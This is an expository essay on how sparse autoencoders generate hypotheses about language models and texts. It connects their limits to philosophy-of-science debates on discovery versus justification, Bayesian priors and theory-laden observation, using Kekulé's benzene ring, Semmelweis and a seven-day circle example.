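# Discovery and justification in findings from sparse autoencoders

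## Sparse dictionaries and the hypotheses drawn from them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, such as the language model behind a chatbot. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few parts, drawn from a stock of thousands or millions. Many parts are active on texts with something obvious in common, such as Arabic script or citations in scientific papers. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what goes on inside neural networks, look through these parts for hypotheses about the network, and lately also about the texts. Philosophers of science have long distinguished finding a hypothesis from assessing the evidence for it. The distinction matters in practice here because SAEs suggest a great many hypotheses and are known to be imperfect.

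### Activations and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Each layer of the model updates the list, and the list at a given layer is the token's activation there. An activation is a vector, a point in a space with one dimension for each number. Embedding models, a related kind of network, produce one vector for a whole text. For instance, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small turns a headline into 1,536 numbers.

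Reading an activation number by number, or "neuron by neuron", mostly fails. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) recounts how researchers found that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated kinds of input. Larger components, such as the attention heads that move information between tokens, were no easier to interpret.

The usual explanation for why single neurons respond to several things is superposition, in which the model represents more properties than it has dimensions by giving each property its own direction, nearly at right angles to the others. The properties interfere with each other only a little if few are present at once. Each neuron then takes part in many directions, which would explain its mixed responses. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress that superposition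 remains a hypothesis for large language models. Neurons can respond to several things even when the model has enough dimensions for every property, and dictionary methods can find readable directions even where there is no superposition.

Researchers use the word "feature" both for a property that the studied model represents and for a unit of the SAE. A unit may not correspond to such a property, so it helps to reserve "feature" for the property and call the unit a "latent".

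### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation $x$ into a list $z$ of latent activations, and the decoder turns $z$ back into an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the original. In the standard form that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, take as their baseline,

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{pre}}.$$

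The encoder subtracts an offset, computes a score for each latent, and applies ReLU, which replaces negative scores with zero. Each column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the direction belonging to one latent. The decoder multiplies each direction by its latent's activation and sums the results. The set of directions is called the dictionary, and it usually has many more members than the model's activation vector has entries. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on deep learning theory, describes the columns as "candidate feature directions", which is apt because whether a latent matches a feature of the model is itself a hypothesis.

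Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to make this loss small, averaged over many activations:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1.$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the latent activations multiplied by a constant $\lambda$, so every active latent adds to the loss.

A toy example shows how the penalty trades accuracy for sparsity. The activation is $x = (3.1, 3.9, 2.0)$, the offsets are zero, and the dictionary has four directions: the three axes $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, and a slanted direction $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$. The three axes reproduce the activation exactly, with latent activations of 3.1, 3.9 and 2.0. Five units of the slanted direction plus two units of the third axis give $(3, 4, 2)$, which is off by 0.1 in two places, a squared error of 0.02. With $\lambda = 1$, the loss is $0 + 9.0 = 9.0$ for the exact description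 and $0.02 + 7 = 7.02$ for the two-latent description, so training favours the less accurate one. With $\lambda = 0$, the exact description has the lower loss, so it is the penalty that makes training favour two latents over three.

The penalty also causes shrinkage, meaning that the SAE understates how strongly each part is present. In the toy case, lowering the latent activations from 5 and 2 to roughly 4.5 and 1.5 reduces the loss further, to about 6.5. Gao and colleagues avoid this with a variant called TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest latent scores, sets the rest to zero and drops the penalty from the loss. Other designs enforce sparsity differently, and each makes its own assumptions.

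Gao and colleagues trained a TopK dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations. They also point out that a low reconstruction loss does not guarantee useful latents. An infinitely wide dictionary with one active latent per input could reconstruct every activation perfectly by storing a separate direction for each, but it would reveal no structure.

### From dictionary to hypothesis

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) give an unusually complete account of how a dictionary yields a hypothesis. One of their datasets comes from Upworthy, a website that randomly showed readers different headlines for the same article and recorded the clicks. They used it to study which properties of a headline are associated with more clicks.

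Movva and colleagues began by training SAEs on embeddings of the headlines. Researchers must choose how many latents the dictionary has and how many can be active at once, and these choices determine how specific the learned concepts are. In a hypothetical example about restaurant reviews, Movva and colleagues describe a dictionary of 16 latents with one for mentions of price. A dictionary of 32 may have separate latents for high and low prices. For the headlines, they combined a dictionary of 256 latents with one of 32, because those sizes best predicted clicks on a validation set. Researchers who study a language model's own activations must also choose a layer. Gao and colleagues chose one five-sixths of the way through GPT-4.

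Other researchers use an SAE that someone else trained on a general corpus. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) observes that the hypotheses were then, in effect, generated during the original training. The set of possible hypotheses is therefore fixed before anyone looks at the data being studied.

The next step is to pick latents that vary with the behaviour of interest. Movva and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts clicks from latent activations, with a penalty tuned so that exactly 20 latents had nonzero weights. Researchers choose the outcome, the statistical model, the number of latents to keep and what to hold constant. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) adapts the selection step to account for background variables that the researcher names.

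Then someone reads the texts that activate each selected latent most, and the label they give it can depend on which other texts they compare these with. Movva and colleagues compared strongly activating texts with weakly activating ones, while the 2026 variant with covariates compares them with texts on which the latent does not activate. A latent that responds weakly to mild surprise and strongly to shock might get the label "shock" from the first comparison and "surprise" from the second. The label also depends on the cut-off for "strongly activating". On Wikipedia articles, a narrow cut-off gave labels such as "articles about Napoleon" to latents that responded to European leaders in general. Movva and colleagues widened the cut-off, which they acknowledge was a judgment call.

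The reading produces a label, a short description in words. Language models now write most labels. In the headline study, GPT-4o proposed three labels for each latent, a smaller model marked which of 200 texts fit each description, and researchers kept the label that agreed best with the latent's activity. Labels can be wrong even when they score well. Gao and colleagues describe a unit that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An automated scoring method gave a high score to an explanation covering every "stop", which included all the cases where the unit was active but also many where it was not.

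Finally the label becomes a claim: headlines that express surprise get more clicks. Movva and colleagues prove a bound on how much can be lost in passing from latent to label. Let $S$ be the absolute difference in the average outcome (scaled from 0 to 1) between texts that have a property and texts that lack it. Write $Z$ for "the latent is active" and $\hat{Z}$ for "the label applies". Then

$$|S(\hat{Z}) - S(Z)| \le \delta, \qquad \delta = \frac{1 - \min\{\text{recall}, \text{precision}\}}{\min\{\Pr[\hat{Z}=0], \Pr[Z=0]\}},$$

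where recall and precision measure how well latent and label coincide. Suppose that the latent separates outcomes by 0.20 and that latent and label each apply to a tenth of the texts. If recall and precision are both 0.9, $\delta$ is about 0.11, and the label must separate outcomes by at least 0.09. If they are 0.7, $\delta$ is about 0.33 and the bound guarantees nothing. So a latent can predict clicks well while its label does not, and the label needs a test of its own. In the headline study a language model marked fresh headlines for each of the 20 labels, and 15 of the labels, surprise among them, were statistically significant predictors of clicks.

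### Three kinds of claim

The surprise latent suggested a claim about headlines and readers. Such claims are about texts or the world, and they can be true regardless of what happens inside any network. They are still claims about texts even when a language model wrote the texts. For example, *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that GPT-OSS-120B formats its answers as tables more often than a Qwen model does, which anyone can check by counting tables.

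The same latent also suggests that the embedding model represents surprise as a feature. Finding that surprising headlines get more clicks does not establish this claim about the network. The latent might combine several things that the network represents separately, or capture only part of something it represents as one, and its label could still pick out a real pattern in the headlines. Conversely, the unit in the "don't stop" case may well have tracked something definite in the model even though the explanation misdescribed it. Barez and colleagues set a high bar for calling something a feature, requiring that its activation both predict the presence of a concept and causally affect how the model expresses that concept.

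A claim about how a model computes goes further still. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026), which argues for SAEs as instruments of discovery, describes a well-known case from Anthropic. A language model was writing a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" and whose second would end in "rabbit". Researchers decomposed its activations with a close relative of the SAE and found a unit for "rabbit" active before the model had begun the second line, which suggested that the model plans its rhyme in advance. For this claim to hold, the representation of "rabbit" has to be present early, and later steps have to use it. An SAE by itself provides little evidence that later steps use it because, as *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) notes, the SAE's loss depends only on the activations of one layer, not on the computations that produced them or will use them.

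Researchers test claims about a model's computation by intervening on it. One common method is to ablate a latent, which means subtracting its contribution (its direction times its activation) from the model's activations and letting the rest of the computation run. If the output changes, the removed contribution made a difference on that input.

To steer a model, researchers add a multiple of the latent's direction to the model's activations and see what it then writes. Anthropic did this in 2024 with a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the resulting chatbot worked the bridge into its answers.

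### Why imperfect dictionaries are in dispute

Sparse dictionaries leave out a lot of the information in a model's activations. When Gao and colleagues replaced the activations at one layer of GPT-4 with their SAE's reconstructions, GPT-4's predictions worsened to the level of a model trained with about 10% of its computing power. Barez and colleagues warn that a stand-in for a model, such as an SAE, may also contain features that the original model lacks, because two networks can produce the same output by different internal routes.

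Researchers still disagree in 2026 about whether findings from such dictionaries count as evidence. Peng and colleagues trace the disagreement to 2025, when Kantamneni and colleagues compared classifiers built on SAE latents with classifiers built directly on a model's activations, over 113 tasks, and found that the latents gave no advantage. After this and a similar result on steering, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave SAE research a lower priority. Papers from 2026 support both sides. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines whether SAEs beat random baselines at all, while *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that they can outperform simple baselines at steering. Peng and colleagues hold that SAEs can be worse than other tools for acting on known concepts and still be good at finding new ones, which other methods can then check.

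Researchers outside interpretability have begun to work in the same way. Slides from a 2026 National Bureau of Economic Research conference recommend that economists use machine learning to discover what to measure and then analyse it with their conventional tools. This approach is only as good as the conventional analysis. Before they are tested, the hypotheses already depend on the choice of dictionary size, sparsity rule, comparison set and label. Can hypotheses suggested by an imperfect dictionary still be tested fairly?

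## Generating and testing hypotheses in the philosophy of science

Philosophers of science considered the general form of this question long before autoencoders existed. Many of them held that a hypothesis may come from anywhere, because how someone thought of it is separate from the evidence for it. Their favourite example is a dream about benzene that the chemist August Kekulé said he had.

### Kekulé's dream

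A benzene molecule contains six carbon atoms and six hydrogen atoms. In the early 1860s chemists did not know how these atoms were joined, and no instrument could show them, so they had to reason from reactions and from counts of isomers, which are different substances made of the same atoms. In 1865 Kekulé proposed that the carbon atoms form a closed chain. Twenty-five years later, at a celebration of the theory in Berlin, he said the idea had come to him while he dozed by the fire. He had seen rows of atoms twisting like snakes, and one had seized its own tail.

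Proposing a structure for benzene was easier than defending one. The historian Rocke points out in *It Began with a Daydream* that chemists could draw more than 200 structures with benzene's formula if each carbon atom forms four bonds and each hydrogen atom one. Chemists could use isomers to defend a particular structure. If the carbon atoms form a ring with six equivalent positions, replacing any one hydrogen atom with something else gives the same substance. Replacing two gives three possible substances, because the replacements can be neighbours, separated by one position, or opposite each other. A straight chain that the chemist Archibald Couper had implied in 1858 has two kinds of position, at the ends and further in, so a single replacement should give two possible substances.

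In 1861 and 1862, the accepted isomer counts conflicted with a ring structure for benzene. Chemists believed that they could distinguish two isomers of benzene and two or three of benzoic acid, which is benzene with one hydrogen atom replaced. They also believed that benzene had a relative with only five carbon atoms. Rocke remarks that these supposed facts would have ruled out a ring hypothesis. Over the next two years, several chemists showed that the findings were mistaken. The corrected counts fitted the ring, with one isomer when one hydrogen atom is replaced and, it began to appear, three when two are replaced.

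Rocke dates the dream, "if it happened as described", to early 1862. Some scholars doubt that it happened at all, although Rocke is inclined to believe Kekulé. Whether the dream happened seems to make no difference to the chemistry. Several ring-shaped diagrams were already in print by 1862, and if Kekulé had taken the idea from one of them, the isomer counts would support it just as well. Hafner (1979), in *August Kekulé*, quotes Kekulé urging his colleagues to learn to dream, but not to publish their dreams until the waking intellect had examined them.

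### Reichenbach and Popper

The German philosopher Hans Reichenbach introduced the terms "context of discovery" and "context of justification" in *Experience and Prediction* (1938). He observes that real thinking is vague and skips steps, even in great scientists, so no theory of knowledge could be logically complete and also follow people's actual thoughts. He leaves the actual thoughts to psychology. Epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge, should instead work on a "rational reconstruction", a series of justifiable steps that leads from the same starting point to the same conclusion. He compares how a mathematician finds a theorem with how the mathematician presents it to the public. Kekulé's snakes belong to the context of discovery, while his detailed 1866 paper, which argued for the ring from the chemical evidence, is closer to the context of justification.

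*On the Fall of Reichenbach's Contexts* (Aufrecht, 2018) shows that Reichenbach wanted a reconstruction to keep any logical errors in the original thinking, even if that made it a bad argument. He left evaluating the reconstruction to a separate "critical task". On this reading, both of his contexts are descriptive. The context of discovery covers the thoughts as they occurred, and the context of justification covers the tidied argument. Most later writers have used "justification" to mean the evaluation.

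Karl Popper had drawn a similar distinction in German in 1934. Popper (1959), in *The Problem of Induction*, says that how a new idea occurs to someone may interest psychologists but is irrelevant to the logical analysis of scientific knowledge. He argues that there is no logical method of having ideas and that every discovery contains "an irrational element". Logic can study only what happens afterwards, when scientists deduce predictions from the idea and compare them with experimental results. They prefer predictions that the current theory does not imply or even contradicts. If a prediction fails, the new theory is refuted. If it succeeds, the new theory has passed for the time being, though Popper denies that success makes it even probable.

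In *Scientific Inquiry*, Carl Hempel tells Kekulé's story and concludes that scientists may propose any hypothesis they like, provided that they accept only those that survive critical scrutiny. A hypothesis that passes a test gains some support, because the test might have had an unfavourable outcome. Hempel's main example is Ignaz Semmelweis, a Vienna doctor who tried to explain why 11.4% of mothers in one maternity division died of childbed fever in 1846, against 2.7% in the division next door. One theory blamed the terror caused by a priest who walked through the wards with a bell on his way to the dying. Semmelweis had the priest take another route, and mortality did not fall. Then a colleague cut by a scalpel during an autopsy died with the same symptoms, which suggested that doctors were carrying infectious matter from the autopsy room on their hands. Semmelweis made the medical students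 wash their hands in chlorinated lime, and in 1848 mortality was 1.27%. He tested both ideas in the same way, although one came from current opinion and the other from an accident.

Judging a hypothesis by its consequences has not always been the dominant view. Aufrecht (2010), in *Values in Science*, summarises a history by the philosopher Larry Laudan, who divides earlier thinkers into "generators" and "consequentialists". Generators such as Bacon and Newton thought that a scientist justifies a claim by deriving it from observations in the right way. Consequentialists thought that the scientist must compare the claim's consequences with observation. They were the minority in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. Later historical work has found the contrast less sharp than Laudan made it, but both attitudes are easy to recognise in the dispute about SAEs. Given the claim that "headlines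 that express surprise get more clicks", a generator would ask whether the dictionary was a sound way of arriving at it, while a consequentialist would check it against more headlines.

### What the two contexts distinguish

In 1987 the philosopher Paul Hoyningen-Huene showed that writers had been using the terms "discovery" and "justification" to draw several distinctions. Aufrecht lists seven that Hoyningen-Huene found, four of which matter here. Scientists begin testing before they finish discovering, and this weakens some of the four distinctions more than others.

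On the temporal version of the distinction, discovery comes first and justification follows. Kekulé's work on benzene does not fit this. He may have had the image in 1862, seems to have written a draft in 1864, and published a hesitant paper in 1865 and a confident one in 1866. The 1866 paper proposed a ring with alternating single and double bonds. Compounds with replacements at two neighbouring positions should then have differed slightly, depending on whether a single or a double bond lay between them, but the chemical evidence pointed to complete symmetry. This led Kekulé to suggest a new hypothesis in 1872, that the bonds rapidly change places. Semmelweis also widened his theory after eleven of twelve women died when doctors examined them with hands contaminated by a living patient rather than a corpse. Schickore writes in *Genres of justification* that most historians and philosophers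 reject the temporal version for this sort of reason.

Another version of the distinction between discovery and justification separates the process of producing ideas from the process of criticising them. Two processes can run at the same time and still be distinct, so overlap alone does not refute this version. But the same piece of reasoning often both produces and criticises ideas. A chemist who rejects a structure because it would need a carbon atom with five bonds is criticising one idea and, in the same step, narrowing the search for the next. This version is usable as a rough way to sort activities, but it will not sort every step.

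In another version of the distinction, psychologists and historians should study discovery empirically, while justification should be studied by logic alone. Timing is not a problem for this version, but it fails because logic alone cannot determine how good a test was. Whether the isomer counts of 1861 refuted the ring depended on how well chemists could tell one substance from another, which was a question about laboratory technique. Hoyningen-Huene concludes that Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of scientific revolutions, was challenging this version, despite his reputation for rejecting the whole distinction.

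The last version separates description from assessment. Thomas Sturm and Gerd Gigerenzer, whom Aufrecht quotes, express it as two questions about any claim $p$: "How did someone come to accept that p?" and "Is p justified?" Anyone can ask either question at any stage, even about a half-formed idea, so the distinction holds even if discovery and testing overlap. Hoyningen-Huene believes nobody has attacked this core distinction. Aufrecht objects that it does not match what Reichenbach meant, since both of his contexts were largely descriptive. That is a good reason not to call the distinction Reichenbach's, but no reason to give it up. Schickore finds it convincing in the abstract but thinks it cannot be maintained in practice, because nobody can assess scientists' arguments without studying how scientists present them in papers, textbooks and proposals.

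Describing how someone came to accept a claim is different from assessing whether the claim is justified, but the description may still provide evidence for the assessment. For example, how a witness learned something affects how far a court should believe it. Popper's claim that origins are irrelevant to justification therefore does not follow from the distinction alone and needs its own defence.

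### Objections from the study of discovery

Schiemann's *Criticizing a Difference of Contexts* sums up the last century's criticism of Reichenbach's view as the charge that it was very one-sided. Much of this criticism came from philosophers who thought Reichenbach and Popper had been too quick to leave the study of discovery to psychology.

Norwood Russell Hanson argued in the late 1950s that scientists have reasons for suggesting a hypothesis, and that these differ from their reasons for accepting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* sets out his pattern of inference. If a surprising phenomenon would not be surprising were a hypothesis of a certain type true, then there is good reason to work out a hypothesis of that type. Suppose, for instance, that some headlines draw far more clicks than others on the same article. This would be expected if readers liked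 being surprised, so surprise is worth looking into.

Critics replied that the pattern allows too many hypotheses, since several will usually explain the same phenomenon, just as more than 200 structures fitted the formula of benzene. The pattern also does not explain how people come up with a hypothesis, because the hypothesis already appears in the second step. Historians no longer accept Hanson's account of his main example, Kepler's discovery that the orbit of Mars is an ellipse. Still, Hanson was right that people can reason well or badly on the way to a hypothesis, which counts against Popper's picture of discovery as inspiration. Hanson's point does not change the distinction between description and assessment, since a reason to investigate a hypothesis is weaker than a reason to believe it.

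Kuhn's more fundamental objection was that no single act was the discovery of oxygen, because investigators had to learn "both that something is and what it is". Carl Scheele and Joseph Priestley independently obtained the gas by heating solids, but Scheele's work remained unpublished until after 1777 and Priestley did not recognise the gas as a new kind. In 1777 Antoine Lavoisier presented a theory of combustion based on it. However, he thought oxygen was a "principle of acidity", not an element, and that it formed a gas when combined with caloric, the supposed substance of heat. Kuhn counted all of this work as part of the discovery.

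If Kuhn is right, there need not be a finished hypothesis before testing begins, and the temporal version of the distinction between discovery and justification cannot be repaired. Hypotheses can still be assessed on their evidence, however. A historian can ask what evidence Lavoisier had for the principle of acidity, and chemists later abandoned that principle while keeping oxygen. But Kuhn's example also raises a worry that this reply does not address. Investigators who take both their hypothesis and the concepts they use to describe the results from the same theory may not be testing the hypothesis independently. Philosophers call this dependence of observation on prior assumptions theory-ladenness, and it is the most troublesome of the objections for SAEs.

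Another group of critics thought that two contexts were too few. Most ideas never reach a serious test, so someone must judge which ones deserve the effort. Laudan called this stage the context of pursuit. Others call judging a hypothesis promising "weak" evaluation, and judging it true or approximately true "strong" evaluation. Whether to pursue a hypothesis also depends on how hard it is to test. Semmelweis changed the position in which women gave birth to match the practice in the safer division, although he thought it unlikely to help. It was worth trying because the change was simple and there were many deaths, but it had no effect.

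Thomas Nickles, who defended the study of discovery as a rational activity, argued that some of the reasoning that leads to a hypothesis also justifies it. Researchers can support a claim by showing that they could have derived it from results they now regard as established, however they first thought of it. Nickles called this generative justification. A chemist in 1865 could have justified the benzene ring this way, by starting from the corrected isomer counts and eliminating structures that did not fit. Generative justification adds to Popper's account, in which support comes only from testing predictions. It does not make Kekulé's dream evidence for the ring, because the ring is justified by a derivation he might have made rather than by the route he described.

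Leplin (1987), in *The Bearing of Discovery on Justification*, thinks that critics such as Hanson misjudged how much the distinction between discovery and justification excludes. In his view, its point is that epistemology is normative and concerns the approval an idea deserves, whether or not anyone gives it. How scientists actually received and judged an idea is descriptive, so it belongs with discovery just as much as dreams do. Leplin therefore finds the complaint that philosophers ignore the genesis of ideas "ironically conservative", since on this understanding they would have to ignore the reception of ideas as well. For example, most German chemists soon adopted the benzene ring, at least as a useful convention. By Leplin's standard, this is a fact about the chemists, and it is evidence about benzene only if we also assume that they were good judges of such things.

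### When the origin of a hypothesis counts as evidence

The same kind of premise can turn the source of a hypothesis into evidence. If many of a source's earlier suggestions proved correct, a new one deserves more confidence before anyone tests it. Bayes's theorem gives this a definite place. For a hypothesis $H$ and a test result $E$,

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E \mid H)\,P(H) + P(E \mid \neg H)\,P(\neg H)}.$$

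Here $P(H)$ is the prior probability, the confidence that $H$ deserves before the test. $P(E \mid H)$ and $P(E \mid \neg H)$ are the chances of the result if $H$ is true and if it is false. *The Appraisal of Theories* (1991) treats prior probabilities as judgements of plausibility. These judgements belong to justification because Bayes' theorem cannot be applied without a prior, though they look like mere aids to discovery to someone like Kuhn, who did not think of confirmation in Bayesian terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* likewise treats prior plausibility as one of the two basic components of a Bayesian inference. The other is the chances of the evidence under each hypothesis.

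Suppose 30% of the hypotheses from one source are true, but only 3% of those from another. In the same test, 90% of true hypotheses and 10% of false ones pass. Of 1,000 hypotheses from the first source, 270 of the 300 true ones pass, along with 70 of the 700 false ones, so 79% of those that pass are true. Of 1,000 from the second source, 27 of the 30 true ones pass, along with 97 of the 970 false ones, so only 22% of those that pass are true.

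| Share of the source's hypotheses that are true | Probability of truth after one pass | After two independent passes | After one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 79% | 97% | 5% |
| 3% | 22% | 71% | 0.3% |

Passing the test multiplies the odds that a hypothesis is true by nine, whichever source it came from. But hypotheses from the worse source start with odds about 14 times lower, so they need evidence that multiplies their odds by about 14 times as much to reach the same probability. Popper's claim that a hypothesis's source is irrelevant is therefore right about how much a given test result should change our confidence, but wrong about how confident we should be.

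To estimate the figures of 30% and 3%, someone must check a fair sample of the source's earlier hypotheses by means that do not rely on the source. Kekulé's dreams have no such record. He told of one other dream, on a London omnibus in 1855, which he said had given him his first idea of molecular structure. But he did not report any failures, so we cannot tell how often his dreams were right. The average for dreams in general is also a poor guide to the dream of an expert who has been working on the problem. The more that is known about a particular hypothesis, such as how well it fits the rest of chemistry, the less the average record of its source should matter.

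The origin of a hypothesis also matters when the data that suggested it are reused as evidence for it. If a researcher looks through many hypotheses and keeps one because it fits the data, that hypothesis will fit whether it is true or false. Both chances of a fit in the theorem are then close to 1, so the fit barely changes the probability of the hypothesis. A probability of 30% stays near 30%, and one of 3% stays near 3%. Statisticians separate exploratory from confirmatory analysis for this reason.

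The date of Kekulé's dream may matter. If he thought of the benzene ring in 1862, the corrected isomer counts of the next two years had no part in suggesting it and could have ruled it out. If he found it in 1864 by looking for a structure that fitted the new counts, their agreement with it is less impressive.

In 1973 Elie Zahar proposed that a known fact can still count as novel support for a theory if it did not guide the theory's construction. He thought that special relativity had such support from the Michelson–Morley experiment, which had failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether. This is true only if the experiment did not guide Einstein, and Leplin remarks that Zahar had no evidence that it didn't. Some philosophers dislike letting the weight of evidence depend in this way on how a theorist arrived at a theory.

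It is often easier to ask how much the inventor could adjust the hypothesis. A ring with six equivalent positions implies one isomer when one hydrogen is replaced and three when two are, regardless of what Kekulé knew or hoped. He could not have adjusted the ring to give four, but he could have chosen among the 200 or so structures, and the risk in that choice depends on how many wrong ones would have fitted the counts equally well. By contrast, a curve with as many adjustable constants as data points can usually pass through all of them, so the fit does not support it.

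### A minimal version for sparse autoencoders

These arguments leave a weaker claim than Popper's, but one that is easier to defend. A bad source does not refute the hypotheses it suggests, and passing a test supports a hypothesis provided that a false hypothesis would be more likely to fail the test than a true one. If 90% of true hypotheses and 90% of false ones pass a test, passing it is not evidence for a hypothesis, even though some hypotheses fail it.

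Movva and colleagues' test on fresh headlines meets this condition for claims about readers, and five of the 20 labels failed the test. Someone who distrusts SAEs can reasonably start with a low prior for all 20 labels and ask for more evidence before believing the other 15, but that distrust doesn't justify ignoring the test result.

Claims about the inside of a network are harder, and a simple example from Hempel suggests why. If we measure the length of a copper rod at several temperatures, we can produce a hypothesis mechanically by fitting a curve to the points. This works because we have already assumed that length depends on temperature alone. The same procedure fails for the volume of a gas under a movable piston, because volume also depends on pressure, and curve fitting cannot supply the missing variable. Training an SAE also produces hypotheses mechanically. It selects a set of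 directions on the assumption that the network's activity is a sparse sum of directions, and a test of one latent might count against that latent without testing the assumption.

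## The argument that a test inherits the dictionary's framing

An SAE is like an instrument whose design assumes something about what researchers will find with it. Philosophers of science have studied when this kind of dependence on theory does harm, and their answer leads to an argument against many findings from sparse dictionaries.

### Theory-laden observation

*Physical Theory and Experiment* (1976), an English version of a 1906 chapter by the French physicist Pierre Duhem, starts from the physiologist Claude Bernard's advice that experimenters set their theories aside until the experiment is over. Duhem thought that physicists could not follow this advice, because they need theory to set up and read their instruments. For example, someone who reads a temperature from a column of mercury assumes that mercury expands steadily as it warms.

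Hanson introduced the term "theory-laden" in 1958. Kepler thought that the Earth circles the Sun, and Tycho Brahe thought that the Sun circles the Earth. Hanson asked whether the two see the same thing at dawn, and argued that in one sense they do not. Norton (2025), in *The Terminal Obsession*, replies that Hanson confused two meanings of "see". The same light reaches both astronomers' eyes, but they understand it differently.

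Kuhn's version was more radical. He argued that scientists with rival theories lack a neutral language for their results, so debate cannot prove one theory superior to another. He drew partly on an experiment in which people who glimpsed a black four of hearts reported an ordinary red one.

The history of chemistry counts against this strong claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009) describes a test for gases that Priestley taught to Lavoisier. The chemist traps a gas over water in a marked tube, adds what we now call nitric oxide, and sees how much the water level changes. Priestley thought the change measured phlogiston, a substance that burning supposedly released. Lavoisier came to think it measured free oxygen, but they still reported the same water levels.

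Norton calls this kind of step "winding back". Scientists who disagree about a result return to an earlier stage of the experiment that they can describe without either of the disputed theories. Their description will still contain some theory, such as the idea that the marks on the tube are evenly spaced, but none that favours either side.

### When theory in the instrument is harmless

The easiest case is an experiment that tests one theory using an instrument that relies on another. A biologist who looks at cells through an optical microscope relies on optics, which implies nothing about how cells divide. In *Perception and Observation Unladened*, Votsis recounts an argument by Ian Hacking that goes a little further. Optical and electron microscopes rely on different theories and still produce the same reports, so neither theory is likely to be responsible for what the reports contain.

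Sometimes the two theories overlap. Suppose someone uses a mercury thermometer to test whether all substances expand when heated. The thermometer works only if mercury expands when heated, so the test assumes part of what it is testing. But an iron rod that shrank as the mercury rose would still count against the theory. Votsis credits Allan Franklin and colleagues with the general point that an instrument can refute the theory it depends on.

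Robert Millikan's measurements of electric charge on drops of oil are a similar case. Millikan assumed that charge comes in equal units and described his results in those terms, but his measurements could still have shown that it does not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the serious problem arises when an assumption guarantees a favourable result, and we have to check for this case by case.

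The check can be difficult. Physicists use models based on general relativity to extract faint gravitational-wave signals from noise. The signals come from colliding black holes, and general relativity has had little other testing under those conditions. Because the extracted signal alone cannot confirm the models, physicists run two tests that general relativity could have failed. They subtract the fitted signal from the data and see whether the remainder looks like noise. They also estimate the black holes' properties separately from the low-frequency and high-frequency parts of the signal and compare the answers.

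For a claim about which headlines people click on, an SAE resembles the biologist's microscope, because it relies on a theory about activations rather than about readers. But the claim that a latent matches a feature of the model relies on the same theory as the SAE, that the model's features are sparse directions. Whether this is a problem depends on whether the usual tests could have revealed features of another form.

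### The argument

The case against relying on those tests runs as follows.

1. An SAE describes every activation as a sum of single directions, few of them active at once, whatever form the model's features really have.
2. Researchers who draw a hypothesis from the dictionary state it in terms of those directions, for example "this latent is a feature of the model".
3. They usually test the hypothesis by reading the latent, by ablating it or steering with it, and by comparing it with other latents.
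4. A result supports a hypothesis against a rival only if the result is more probable under the hypothesis than under the rival.
5. Some rivals divide up the model differently and make the same results just as probable.
6. So a latent can pass all these tests without gaining any support against those rivals.

The conclusion is consistent with a passed test being good evidence that a latent is not noise, or that its label is right. The argument also gives no reason to think that the latent fails to match a feature. It depends mostly on premise 5, which needs an example.

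A test can depend on the dictionary in three ways, each with a different remedy. The first is selection dependence, which arises when researchers test a hypothesis on the same data they used to select it. The hypothesis will fit those data whether or not it is true. Testing it on fresh data removes this dependence. The problem is common to all searches, whether or not they use SAEs.

Measurement dependence arises when the test reads or changes the model through the latent under test. Suppose researchers show that a "Tuesday" latent is active on new texts about Tuesday. The new texts remove selection dependence, but the latent's own encoder still determines when it counts as active, so a fault in the encoder affects both the hypothesis and the test. To remove measurement dependence, researchers need to measure the same property without using the latent. They can label texts by hand, train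 a classifier on the raw activations, or change the words of the input and record the model's output.

Vocabulary dependence arises when researchers state all the hypotheses they compare in the dictionary's units, so they don't test any other way of dividing up the model. Neither fresh data nor a second measurement helps. Researchers have to include at least one rival hypothesis stated in different units, even if they don't believe it, and find a result that it and the dictionary's hypothesis predict differently.

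### Seven days on a circle

A hypothetical model represents the day of the week in a two-dimensional subspace of its activation space. The seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, about 51.4 degrees apart. Monday is at (1, 0), Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78), Wednesday at (−0.22, 0.97), and so on to Sunday at (0.62, −0.78).

A dictionary of seven latents, each with the direction of one day, can describe these activations perfectly. For each latent, the encoder takes the dot product of the activation with the latent's direction, which measures how closely the two point the same way. It then subtracts 0.7, divides by 0.3 and replaces a negative result with zero. When the day is Monday, the dot product is 1 for the Monday latent, so its activation is 1. The dot product is 0.62 for the Tuesday and Sunday latents and lower for the other four, so all six are below 0.7 and stay at zero. The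 decoder then returns exactly (1, 0).

Training would also favour this dictionary. If every direction has length 1, the latent activations in an exact reconstruction of a point on this circle must add up to at least 1. The seven latents achieve that minimum, while two perpendicular axes would need a total of about 1.4 to describe Tuesday. The sparsity penalty therefore leads to seven latents even if the model treats the day as a single quantity, the angle.

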